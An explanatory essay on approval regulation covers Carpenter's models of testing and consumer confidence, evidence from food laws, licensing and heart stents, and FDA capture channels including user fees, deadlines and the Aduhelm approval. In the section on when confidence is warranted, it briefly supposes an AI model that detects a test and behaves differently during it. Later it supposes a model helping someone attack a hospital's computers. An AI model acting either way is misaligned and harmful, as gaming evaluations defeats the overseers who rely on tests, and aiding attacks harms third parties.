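Slow reviews may have a similar effect. *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) compared disease categories using drugs approved between 1999 and 2005. For every three extra months of review, a category had about one fewer drug in development. Firms may have been avoiding the delay, but some diseases are harder to treat, which could both slow the review and discourage development.

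None of these studies shows whether the public lost anything. Discouraging bad products is one purpose of approval regulation, and Carpenter stresses that policy implications depend on the value of the treatments firms gave up. The 2007 model cannot answer this question, because its assumptions guarantee that every abandoned product would have fallen short of the standard. Carpenter and Ting note that with more rounds of testing, a firm might abandon a good product after an unlucky first result, which would be a Type II error the regulator never sees.

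Finding such errors would require knowing why projects ended. The dissertation *Competition and Attrition in Drug Development* notes that researchers rarely observe the reason, and that firms sometimes drop drugs because of competition as well as poor results. Managers' pay can also affect which drugs continue. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) found that when companies rewarded managers for moving projects forward, the managers sent more of the company's own drugs into clinical trials, and those drugs were less promising. In the model, the firm is a single decision-maker that gains only from approval. A manager with a bonus for starting the next trial may keep testing a drug that such a firm would abandon.

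## How approval affects consumer confidence

The trials a firm runs to satisfy a regulator can also help people decide whether to use its product. A doctor considering a new drug can look up results that the company might never have produced if it could have sold the drug without them. In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) argue that this information makes people more willing to use new products, even if the regulator does little to improve safety. They wrote after the 2008 financial crisis, when the law professor Elizabeth Warren was proposing a commission to review mortgages, credit cards and other financial products for safety.

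Critics of approval regulation usually expect it to restrict supply, raise prices and reduce consumption. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, it can also increase demand, and a cost-benefit analysis limited to the injuries avoided would understate the benefit.

### The argument in four steps

1. The regulator demands higher quality than the firm does before a product goes on sale.
2. The firm therefore runs tests that it would otherwise have skipped.
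3. The tests leave users less uncertain about the quality of the products on the market.
4. Users therefore adopt new products more readily and switch sooner to better ones, even if they are indifferent to risk.

The first two steps come from Carpenter and Ting's submission game. In that game, a firm that didn't need approval would release its product untested, because testing costs money and does not raise the product's expected quality.

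Carpenter and colleagues express the third step as second-order stochastic dominance. One distribution of quality dominates another in this sense if everyone who wants more quality and dislikes risk would prefer it or be indifferent. Equivalently, for every quality level c, the dominant distribution's average shortfall below c is no larger than the other's, counting quality above c as a shortfall of zero. For example, a product whose quality is certain to be 5 dominates one that is equally likely to be 3 or 7. With c at 5, the average shortfall is 0 for the certain product and 1 for the uncertain one.

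A risk-neutral consumer would value those two products equally, since both have an expected quality of 5. The fourth step therefore needs a separate argument.

The third step does not always hold either. The proof in the 2009 manuscript assumes that every extra test reduces the variance. But a success can raise it, and products win approval because of their successes. In the earlier example of 1,000 products, 200 start with 3 successes in 10 trials and 800 with 2 in 10. If firms released them all untested, their average quality would be 0.22, with a variance of 0.017. Products approved after one successful test have a higher average quality, 0.32, but also a higher variance, 0.020.

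The approved products still dominate the untested ones, but only because they are better. With stronger products, a further success also reduces uncertainty. For a product that starts with 7 successes in 10, it lowers the variance from 0.0191 to 0.0165. Approval is therefore more likely to reduce uncertainty where most products were already fairly good.

### How users learn and switch

In the second half of the model, a person uses one product at a time and learns about its quality from experience. The person's initial belief about an untried product's quality is a normal distribution. Each period of use provides a noisy signal, and the variance of the belief falls by the same formula as the regulator's in Carpenter's 2004 model. Suppose the initial variance is 4 for an unregulated product and 1 for a regulated one, and the noise variance is 4.

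| Periods of use | Variance, unregulated | Variance, regulated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The gap shrinks from 3 to 0.3 in four periods. If approval affects behaviour in this way, most of the effect should come when people decide whether to try a product.

Users rank products by a measure called the Gittins index. This is the smallest guaranteed reward that a person would accept in place of an uncertain product, allowing for the chance to drop the product later. People start with the highest-ranked product and keep it until their estimate of its quality falls to a barrier set by the next-best alternative. Carpenter and colleagues draw three conclusions:

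- If two new products look equally good and both are better than the current one, people switch sooner to the regulated one.
- A regulated product can win even if it looks slightly worse at first.
- People in a regulated market respond more to price. In an unregulated market they hold on to an expensive product for longer because they are less sure of the cheaper ones.

### Does uncertainty put people off trying?

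In standard theory, a more uncertain product is worth more to try, because the user can keep it if it turns out well and drop it if it turns out badly. The fourth step requires the opposite. Carpenter and colleagues add a cost of abandoning a product, which makes it worth less to a person who later returns to it. In Carpenter's 2009 slides, the result also depends on a positive cost of switching.

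An example shows the effect such a cost can have. A person needs a product for ten months and already has one that provides a benefit of 5 a month. Two untried alternatives, one approved and one unapproved, each have an expected benefit of 5 a month. The approved one is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6, and the unapproved one 2 or 8. After a month's use, the person learns the new product's value and can keep it or return to the old one. Staying with the old product throughout would yield a total benefit of 50.

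| Monthly value of the old product on return | Try the approved product | Try the unapproved product | Learn the unapproved product's quality first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (no cost of leaving) | 54.5 | 63.5 | 65 |
| 4 | 50 | 59 | 65 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 65 |

When there is no cost to abandoning a product, the unapproved product is clearly the better one to try. A higher cost reduces this advantage and eventually removes it, but never makes the approved product the better one to try. This holds generally for people who are indifferent to risk. They can keep the new product or go back, whichever is better, so a wider spread of possible quality increases their gains from good outcomes more than their losses from bad ones. The fourth step therefore still fails when abandoning a product has a cost.

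The mathematics in the manuscript has a related problem. An earlier formula raises the barrier when uncertainty is greater, but the proof of the main result lowers it. Lowering it is the standard result, since someone with more to learn about a product should be more patient with it. The relevant uncertainty is about the product already in use, so the result implies that people give up sooner on a well-understood product that disappoints them, not that they move sooner to a well-understood alternative.

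The conclusion can still be right for other reasons. Many patients presumably dislike risk, and may prefer the approved product for that reason. The last column of the table shows a reason that applies even to people indifferent to risk. If tests reveal the unapproved product's quality in advance, a person can adopt it when it is worth 8 and ignore it when it is worth 2. This information is worth only 1.5 when leaving is free, but 15 when the old product loses most of its value. A cost of abandonment therefore strengthens the case for testing, but only if users learn which products are good, and not merely that uncertainty has fallen in general.

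The published version, *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010), adjusts the claim slightly. The 2009 abstract predicts more consumption of the regulated product. The 2010 abstract begins by predicting more consumption of *superior* products, a narrower claim that is easier to defend, but it also keeps the prediction of higher consumption overall.

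### When confidence is warranted

Carpenter and colleagues assume that the tests are unbiased and that nobody can anticipate their results. This assumption would fail if a firm tested its product only on the patients most likely to benefit, or if an AI model detected a test and behaved differently during it.

They also assume that everyone sees the results, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. People choosing between drugs often don't see even published trials, partly because advertising reaches them first. Carpenter and colleagues suggest public registries of trials and "academic detailing", in which people with little or no stake in sales visit doctors to explain the evidence. If a regulator approves a product but keeps the results secret, users learn only that it passed.

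Finally, users have to trust the regulator. If they think the firm has deceived the regulator, or that the regulator is negligent or colluding with the firm, approval will not reduce their uncertainty. A false belief that a regulator is captured can therefore damage confidence as much as real capture. Even if users distrusted the regulator, it could still protect them by keeping bad products off the market.

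Confidence can also be too high. Suppose two people, one confident and one uncertain, both expect a product to have a quality of 8. Its true quality is 4, and their average result over four periods of use is also 4. With the variances in the earlier example, the uncertain person now estimates the quality at 4.8, while the confident person still estimates it at 6. Revising slowly would be sensible if approval had justified that confidence, because a few bad periods would probably be bad luck. But when approval rests on biased tests, the same confidence keeps people using a poor product for longer.

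The model leaves out fraud and sudden failures, such as the exploding toaster that Warren used as an analogy for dangerous loans. It also leaves out psychological biases. Carpenter and colleagues concede that people who unknowingly rely on biased information may switch products more readily, but not necessarily to ones that benefit them. Measures of use or trust alone therefore cannot show that approval is working.

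### How lost trust can weaken a regulator

If an agency's support, staff and powers depend on its reputation, as Carpenter argues, a loss of trust might cause trust to fall further. A weakened agency may examine products less thoroughly or give in more often to firms and patient groups. Its decisions would then be less informative, and users would have better reason to ignore them. If users ignore approval, it becomes less valuable to firms, which then have less reason to do more than the law requires.

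A legal veto slows this process because firms still need permission even when the public has a low opinion of the agency. A voluntary scheme lacks this protection because firms can leave once approval no longer attracts customers.

A regulator would lose little by being careless if people trusted it whatever it did. The public therefore benefits most when trust responds to the agency's record, but this requires people to learn about its errors. Because people usually don't notice when a regulator rejects a good product (a Type II error), trust probably responds more to approvals of bad products (Type I errors).

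Carpenter and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the FDA appeared to have suffered "a material loss of public confidence" in recent years. They gave no figures and did not check whether people had become slower to use new drugs as a result.

### Food laws and drug withdrawals

Carpenter proposes a test in his slides. If approval mainly restricts supply, consumption should fall after the government introduces it, but if approval mainly creates confidence, consumption should rise. A rise would be evidence against the critics' prediction, but it would not show that confidence was the cause, since people would also buy more if the products had improved.

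One of his main examples is American food regulation. By the late nineteenth century, manufacturers could use new chemistry to adulterate food in ways that buyers could not detect, such as substituting cheap glucose for maple syrup. Many states responded by requiring accurate labels. *The Origins of State Pure Food Regulation* (Law, 2003) used state data on food prices and consumption to test whether traditional producers had obtained these laws to keep out new substitutes or whether the laws helped buyers who could not judge quality. Law found that the evidence fitted the second explanation better. Carpenter and colleagues report that the study associated regulation with higher consumption of the regulated foods.

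This supports the idea that better information can increase demand, but the food laws, unlike approval regulation, did not require manufacturers to test a product and wait for permission to sell it. Buyers were also uncertain for a different reason. In the model, people learn about a product by using it, but buyers of adulterated food might never learn its quality. For this reason, Law's encyclopedia article on the history of food and drug regulation distinguishes "experience goods", whose quality becomes clear with use, from "credence goods", whose quality remains hidden even after use. Reputation can discipline sellers of experience goods because disappointed customers go elsewhere. It works poorly for credence goods, so regulation can add more there.

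Not every food law helped buyers. In the encyclopedia article *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, Law (2024) explains that conventional producers joined consumers in seeking accurate labels, and contrasts general labelling laws with restrictions on margarine, which dairy producers obtained to limit competition. A rise in butter consumption after such a restriction would hardly be evidence of consumer confidence.

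Carpenter's other example, which is closer to approval, is the FDA's review of older drugs in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The agency removed hundreds of products whose makers had not shown that they worked, even if they were safe. Carpenter points out that much better antidepressants arrived about ten years later, and suggests that the removals made room for them. Scientific progress could explain the timing just as well. He and his coauthors planned to study whether doctors prescribed more confidently after the removals, but in 2009 this was still a hypothesis.

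### Licensing and minority workers

Customers can learn about a worker from a licence, much as they learn about a product from its approval. Law and Sukkoo Kim studied eleven occupations in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and concluded that licensing arose more from customers' lack of information than from industry capture.

Law and Marks (2007), in *Effects of Occupational Licensing Laws on Minorities*, examined whether licensing could help women and Black workers, especially in technical jobs. Customers who cannot judge a worker's skill may use race or sex as a rough guide, which economists call statistical discrimination. A licence gives them information about the individual, so they have less need to rely on race or sex. On the traditional view, licensing would harm these groups, because established workers could use it to exclude competitors.

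States introduced licensing at different times, so Law and Marks could use census records to compare changes in states that introduced it with changes over the same period in states that had not yet done so. They studied nine occupations this way, and also studied doctors and teachers using more detailed data on licensing requirements.

| Group | Increased representation | Reduced representation |
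|---|---|---|
| Women | Engineers, pharmacists, plumbers, registered nurses | Teachers |
| Black workers | Practical nurses, doctors, teachers | Barbers |

The result for Black doctors appeared only when licensing was defined as requiring some college education before medical school. The laws usually exempted people already in the occupation, so workers under 35 provide a better test. Among them, women still gained in pharmacy, plumbing and registered nursing, but the loss for Black barbers and the gain for Black practical nurses disappeared.

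The pattern broadly fits the information theory, since most of the gains came in occupations where customers would struggle to judge quality. However, Klein, Powell and Vorotnikov (2012), in *Was Occupational Licensing Good for Minorities?*, object that the census recorded people's occupations, not whether they had a licence, so an increase in Black plumbers might include many working illegally. Replying in *Occupational Licensing and Minorities*, Law and Marks (2012) accept that licensing could have raised prices and created a black market in which minority workers were overrepresented. They doubt this explanation because it does not account for why Black doctors and teachers would have gained but not Black barbers, but they concede that their design cannot settle the matter.

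Law and Marks (2017), in *The Labor-Market Effects of Occupational Licensing Laws in Nursing*, found that licensing raised nurses' wages by 5–10%, with no evidence that it reduced the number of nurses. Minority nurses' wages rose faster than others', but the estimated effect on their participation was negative and not statistically significant. We would expect higher wages without fewer workers if licensing increased demand, whereas a simple barrier to entry should have reduced the workforce. The result modestly supports the idea that licensing increased consumer confidence, although nurses may also have become better trained.

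None of these studies measured customers' beliefs, so they are better evidence against the claim that entry rules always shrink a market than for the mechanism in the confidence model.

### Heart stents in Europe and the United States

The most informative evidence comes from coronary stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied stent purchases by 372 American and 416 European hospitals between 2004 and 2013. The European Union required evidence that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required evidence that it was effective, usually from a large randomized trial.

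| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stents on the market | 11 | 39 |
| Stents with a published trial before entry | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of patients in published trials | 1,313 | 280 |

Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier on average. Europeans therefore had more choice but less information.

Because many stents went on sale in Europe while their makers were still testing them for the FDA, Grennan and Town could observe how European doctors reacted as evidence accumulated. Over the first two years, use of these stents rose about 2.7-fold relative to the number of patients who received no stent. Use also became less volatile, which suggests that doctors were becoming more certain of each stent's quality. Use of stents that were not in American trials rose about 1.6-fold and remained volatile.

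Neither the difference in growth between the two groups nor the difference in volatility is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Grennan and Town found no similar pattern for balloons, which are used in the same procedures but face similar rules in both markets. And when a large trial showed that a promising stent called CoStar was less effective than existing ones, its European market share collapsed, so doctors were responding to what the trials found and not simply to the fact that a company was running one.

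Grennan and Town then estimated a model of doctors' choices and used it to simulate different amounts of testing. The table shows the share of patients who would receive a stent after a diagnostic scan of their heart arteries. The loss is how much worse, on average, the chosen stent turns out to be than the doctor expected, converted into dollars.

| Testing before sale | Patients who receive a stent | Average loss per stent |
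|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European requirements | 24.0% | $560 |
| European requirements plus 12 months of US trials | 27.9% | $348 |
| European requirements plus 30 months of US trials | 30.3% | $221 |

On these estimates, European testing almost doubles the use of stents, and further trials add less and less. The figures hold prices and the range of products constant, so they isolate the effect of uncertainty and do not predict what would happen if a government abolished testing. The first row is particularly speculative because every stent in the data had passed at least the European requirements.

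Grennan and Town estimate that, after accounting for the cost and delay of trials, total benefits from stents were highest when trials ran at least 16–17 months longer than Europe required. US policy was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. Europe also benefited from US testing, and they estimate that it would have lost 6.4% of the total benefit from stents if the United States had reduced its testing to the European level.

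These results support the first three steps of Carpenter and colleagues' argument and their prediction that use will rise, but not their explanation of why it rises. Grennan and Town estimate that doctors are averse to risk, whereas Carpenter and colleagues claimed that the effect would occur even if they were not. Doctors also learned almost nothing from using stents, since hospitals did not systematically record how patients with each model fared. If people learn nothing from using a product, they lose the standard reason to prefer an uncertain option, and risk aversion is enough to explain why more testing leads to more use.

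The trial results, rather than an official verdict, gave European doctors confidence. They began using the stents more while the FDA was still waiting for the evidence. A regulator that requires testing and publishes the results might therefore produce much of the same effect on confidence, even if it had no power to approve the product. However, cardiologists follow new research closely, and ordinary consumers may respond much less to published evidence and more to a simple statement that a product has passed.

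### AI spread without approval

AI is a hard case for the confidence argument because lack of approval did not prevent mass adoption. More than a billion people now use AI, and most started without waiting for a regulator to approve a model.

This fits the standard theory of how people try uncertain products. A person can test a free chatbot in a few minutes and go back to a search engine if it is no good. When a product is that easy to abandon, uncertainty about its quality does little to deter people, and the chance that it is remarkably good is a reason to try it. Carpenter and colleagues claimed that people would be slower to adopt unapproved products and to move to better ones, not that they would refuse them. But people adopted chatbots so quickly that approval could have added little to the demand for everyday uses.

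Heavy use does not show that users' confidence is warranted. People can quickly tell whether a chatbot writes a decent letter, but they may never find out that its medical advice was wrong or that its code contained a security flaw. In those respects AI is a credence good, like food that may be adulterated, and years of satisfied use would not correct misplaced confidence. Other risks fall on people who are not users. If a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, user satisfaction would not reveal the harm, because the attacker might be satisfied with the model.

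The case for a confidence effect is stronger when an organisation has to commit itself. A hospital that builds its records and procedures around an AI system cannot easily go back, and it may take years to notice that the system misses a rare diagnosis. Its position is much like the earlier example in which a person's old product loses most of its value, and advance information was worth ten times as much as when leaving was free. Researchers could check this by comparing how quickly hospitals and consumers change models after an independent body publishes test results. If approval creates confidence in AI, hospitals should respond more than consumers, and they should move towards the models that did well instead of just buying more AI.

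## Industry influence on drug approval in practice

Large companies' faster approvals are not enough to show that the drug industry has captured the FDA, because a neutral regulator can also favour the firms it knows best. The industry has more direct ways to influence the agency. It pays for most of the drug review, negotiates the review deadlines, hires former reviewers, pays some of the agency's outside advisers, and gives money to patient groups. Any of these would amount to capture only if the industry used it deliberately and repeatedly to move decisions away from the public interest.

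### Who pays for the review

Taxpayers funded the FDA's review of new drugs until 1992, when the Prescription Drug User Fee Act allowed the agency to charge companies. In return, the FDA promised to decide most applications by set deadlines. Fees covered 7% of the programme's costs in the first year and 75% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* reports $1.36 billion of spending from fees and $399 million from taxes, or about 77% from fees.

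The FDA gains almost nothing financially by approving a particular drug. That makes it unlikely to approve one simply for the money, which is the crudest version of critics' worry that the agency will approve drugs to please the companies that fund it. A company owes the application fee on submission, whatever the FDA later decides. The fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million in 2025, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. A formula in the law sets the total that the agency aims to collect. Annual charges on drugs already approved supply 80% of that total, but one more approval mostly spreads the charges over more products.

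The FDA depends on renewal of the user-fee programme, because the law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate performance goals, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has generally accepted the results unchanged. Patient and consumer groups can comment on the agreement but do not negotiate it. Minutes of a March meeting (FDA, 2026) show that eight officials and seven industry representatives, including some from Eli Lilly, Bayer and Vertex, discussed a draft of the agreement's finance section. The trade group BIO (2026) describes itself as "a lead industry negotiator".

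The industry can win concessions in negotiations with the FDA. The agency had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that ran their first human trials abroad. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that the negotiators appeared to have replaced it with a $2 million discount for companies that ran those trials in the United States.

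So the industry's intent and action are easy to document, but a loss to the public is not. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, an economic evaluation of the fee laws, estimated that the laws were worth $11–13 billion to producers and $5–19 billion to consumers. If that is roughly right, the fees benefited both groups and do not meet the test for capture.

Fees can still distort what the FDA works on. The National Academies found in 2006 that the agency had used its new staff largely to shorten reviews, and warned that limited resources could slow its detection of risks in drugs already on sale. Congress at first let the agency spend fees only on work before approval, and later allowed it to spend them on safety monitoring too. The FDA must also spend a minimum amount of tax money, but this offers limited protection. The minimum is the 1997 level adjusted for inflation, or $288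 million in 2025, so the public's share of funding can keep shrinking as fees grow.

### Deadlines

The FDA aims to decide 90% of applications within a deadline of six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others, down from twelve in 1997. A missed deadline is obvious immediately, whereas the harm from a hurried approval may take years to appear. But a refusal also meets the deadline, so the rule rewards finishing a review, whatever the decision.

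Deadlines clearly changed when the FDA acts. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2012) examined 1,034 drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six as in month four. By month eight, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. For standard drugs, the rate peaked in month twelve, and the peak moved to month ten when the deadline did. It is hard to explain this pattern by anything other than the deadlines.

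It is much less certain that the hurry also made decisions worse. In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and the physician Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a withdrawal or a new "black-box" warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, as a serious problem. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Janet Woodcock, its head of drugs, told CTV News that the agency would not approve a drug that was "not ready" and could always refuse.

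Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five warnings, but said that the FDA's records had missed many too. The corrected figures, in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, are 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before their deadlines and 5% of the 226 others. These are only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful would change the result noticeably. The two sides also seem to have counted deadlines differently. An FDA official quoted in Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* said that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, but the study put only 28% in that group.

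The 2012 article repeated the analysis with 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the priority rating, the year and the firm's experience. The table gives the odds of each later event for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, relative to other drugs. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Later event | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
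| Withdrawal for safety | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company stops selling one form of the drug | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The range for withdrawals is so wide that the true effect could be modest or very large. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage occurs at the end of a review, when officials consult advisers and settle the wording of the label. They found that advisory committees reviewed fewer drugs after deadlines began. They also found fewer committee reviews among drugs approved just before a deadline, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

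FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli remained unconvinced. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they corrected what they considered errors in the data and added other explanatory factors. The association was then neither robust nor statistically significant. The disagreement is partly about which drugs had which problems, so an independent group would need to recode the cases before anyone could rely on either result.

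Regulators also rush when no deadline applies. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.6% of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of serious harm. Companies had not timed their applications to get December decisions, and no agency had a calendar-year target. The most likely explanation is that officials like to finish pending work before a holiday or the end of the year. These findings make it less likely that hurried approvals are favours to industry, although Cohen and colleagues suggest that public attention to the number of approvals may bias officials towards approval.

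Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, studied the speed of the whole review instead of its last weeks, using 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. She adjusted for how widely patients used the drugs, how new they were and whether they had already gone on sale abroad. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious reactions in the drug's first two years and 11% more reported deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, a federal agency that helped fund the study. Fees had little association with harm once she adjusted for speed. Carpenter and Ting's finding on speed and errors suggests the opposite relationship, but their measure of error is a poorer guide to safety than reported reactions.

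Olson's result is plausible, but it does not show that faster review was a mistake, because patients also gained ten months of treatment. Industry and patients both pressed for deadlines, and Congress chose them openly. Deadlines would be closer to capture if the industry defended them after good evidence that they did more harm than good. The draft agreement for 2028–2032 would instead loosen the deadlines slightly by letting the FDA extend a deadline once at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

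### Former reviewers and paid advisers

A reviewer who hopes for a job in industry may be lenient with a future employer. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs at the FDA between 2001 and 2010. They reported in the *BMJ* in 2016 that 26 had left the agency, 15 of them to work or consult for drug companies. The figure shows how common the move is, but it doesn't measure how those people had treated applications. Companies might equally want to hire a demanding reviewer, who knows what the FDA will object to.

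In a better-designed study of the revolving door, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann compared the decisions of individual US patent examiners and found that they granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The same comparison would be difficult at the FDA, because teams review drugs and each reviewer handles few applications. The revolving door is a credible channel of influence on drug approval, but no one has yet measured its effect.

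The evidence on outside advisers is stronger. In a 2014 *Milbank Quarterly* study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of FDA drug committees between 1997 and 2011. Members without financial ties voted for the applicant about 52% of the time, compared with about 63% for those with ties only to the applicant and 84% for those who sat on the applicant's advisory board but no competitor's. Members with ties to both the applicant and its competitors showed no clear bias.

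These differences could partly reflect selection, since a company is likely to recruit experts who already believe in its approach. They also matter less if the biased members are too few to change the outcome. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that excluding members with conflicts would have made the votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed any majority. The FDA can also ignore its advisers. In a study of 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015, Audrey Zhang and colleagues found that the agency disagreed with its advisers 22% of the time and was stricter than they were in three-quarters of those cases.

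Companies can also pay advisers after the vote. In 2018 the journal *Science* examined 107 doctors who had voted on FDA committees and found that 40 had since received more than $10,000 from the makers of drugs they had voted to approve, or from competing firms. The FDA screens advisers for existing ties, so it would not catch an unspoken expectation of future work. But leading specialists get such payments anyway, and a later payment does not show that the adviser expected it when voting.

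### Money for patient groups

Matthew McCoy and colleagues (2017) examined 104 of the largest American patient organisations. At least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39% had a current or former industry executive on the board. Companies can therefore fund some of the pressure that the FDA responds to.

These figures show an opportunity for capture, but they do not show whether funded groups favour their sponsors' drugs over equally promising ones.

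### Aduhelm

The case of Aduhelm, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease, involved several of these channels. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. It then analysed a fuller set of data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The drug did not help patients in the other trial, which had the same design.

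The FDA and Biogen then worked together to interpret the results and wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's advisers. The FDA's clinical reviewers favoured the drug, while its statistical reviewer thought the evidence was too weak. In November 2020 the advisory committee considered whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, given that the other trial had failed. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

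In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm anyway, using accelerated approval instead. This route allows a drug for a serious disease to go on sale if it changes a biological marker in a way that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The agency accepted the removal of amyloid as such a change, although it had not asked the committee to consider this. Three advisers resigned. Biogen set a price of $56,000 a year. In the trials, about 40% of patients on the high dose developed swelling or small bleeds in the brain, often without symptoms.

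Staff of two House committees spent 18 months investigating the FDA's approval of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug and published their findings in December 2022. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, and found that the agency had failed to record some of its contacts properly. The FDA had reviewed the drug under the ordinary standard for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval within about three weeks. The initial label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people in its early stages. Biogen had accepted that wording even though its own staff had reservations about the evidence.

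Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had by then limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, so few people ever took the drug. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

The case for capture is that the FDA helped Biogen argue for approval, departed from its own procedures and overrode its advisers in the company's favour. Biogen worked hard to win approval, but so does every applicant, and close contact with companies also gives the FDA the data and analyses it needs. The episode looks most like Kwak's cultural capture, but a finding of capture would need evidence that Biogen deliberately shaped the officials' outlook and that the episode was not an isolated case.

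Patient demand is a second possible explanation. About six million Americans had Alzheimer's, and the FDA had approved no new type of drug for it since 2003. In Carpenter's model, that combination gives the first product the largest possible payoff. The Alzheimer's Association campaigned for approval. It had received money from Biogen, but industry provided only a small share of its income, and it had reason to want a treatment for its patients regardless of funding.

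Officials may also have sincerely believed that removing amyloid would help. Later evidence makes that belief more credible than it seemed in 2021. Lecanemab, another amyloid drug that Biogen partnered on, slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 people, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023 after its advisers backed it unanimously. The benefit was small and does not fix the problems in the Aduhelm data, but it means the disputed premise was a reasonable scientific bet.

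Honest belief in the drug and patient demand can together explain why the FDA wanted to approve Aduhelm, but they explain less well why it kept poor records, wrote a joint document with the applicant, and changed the basis for approval without consulting its advisers again. Those failures justify concern about industry influence even if nobody can prove capture. The FDA could have avoided all of them and been just as sympathetic to patients.

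### Political influence since 2025

The second Trump administration put a different kind of pressure on the FDA when the health department began dismissing about 3,500 of the agency's employees in April 2025. The department said it would spare reviewers, but many who supported their work left. Fee-funded payroll for drug review nevertheless rose from $918 million in fiscal year 2024 to $972 million in 2025, and Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that industry negotiators questioned the increase. Payroll may have risen partly because half of the fiscal year had passed before the dismissals. The FDA's drug centre also filled only one of four reviewer posts that the fees were meant to fund as its workload grew.

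The drug industry did not welcome the cuts, which suggests that it does not simply want a weak regulator. Companies have paid higher fees for decades to get a well-staffed one, because they lose money when reviews run late.

In June 2025 the FDA announced a new voucher, promising the companies that received one a decision within one or two months. To qualify, a product had to serve a national priority, and the priorities came to include manufacturing in the United States and lower prices. That November, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received vouchers for obesity drugs as they agreed with the White House to reduce prices.

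Cheaper drugs benefit the public, but a drug's price is not evidence that it is safe or works. Under the scheme, two equally promising drugs for the same disease can face very different waits because one company made a deal. This is unequal treatment, but it is closer to political bargaining than to capture by industry, because the government set the terms and the companies made concessions. It would become capture if companies used such deals to obtain a laxer standard as well as a faster decision. A two-month review also leaves far less time for work on labels and outside advice than the deadlines that worried Carpenter and colleagues.

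The agency's leadership changed repeatedly in the same year. Peter Marks, who ran the centre for vaccines and gene therapies, left in March 2025 and accused the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., of wanting his misinformation confirmed. Vinay Prasad, who co-wrote the study of departing reviewers, succeeded him. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy after patients died. Families objected, the activist Laura Loomer attacked Prasad as disloyal to the president, and the agency soon let shipments resume for patients who could still walk. Prasad resigned and returned within two weeks. The company, the patients and the president's allies had all pushed in the same direction, so we can't tell from the reversal which of them mattered.

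George Tidmarsh, the head of the drug centre, resigned in November. A company had accused him in a lawsuit of using his office to hurt a former business associate. He denied it. Richard Pazdur, a veteran of the agency's cancer reviews, replaced him and announced his retirement about three weeks later. If the allegation were true, Tidmarsh would have abused his power against a regulated firm, which the theory of capture does not cover.

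### Too strict or too lenient

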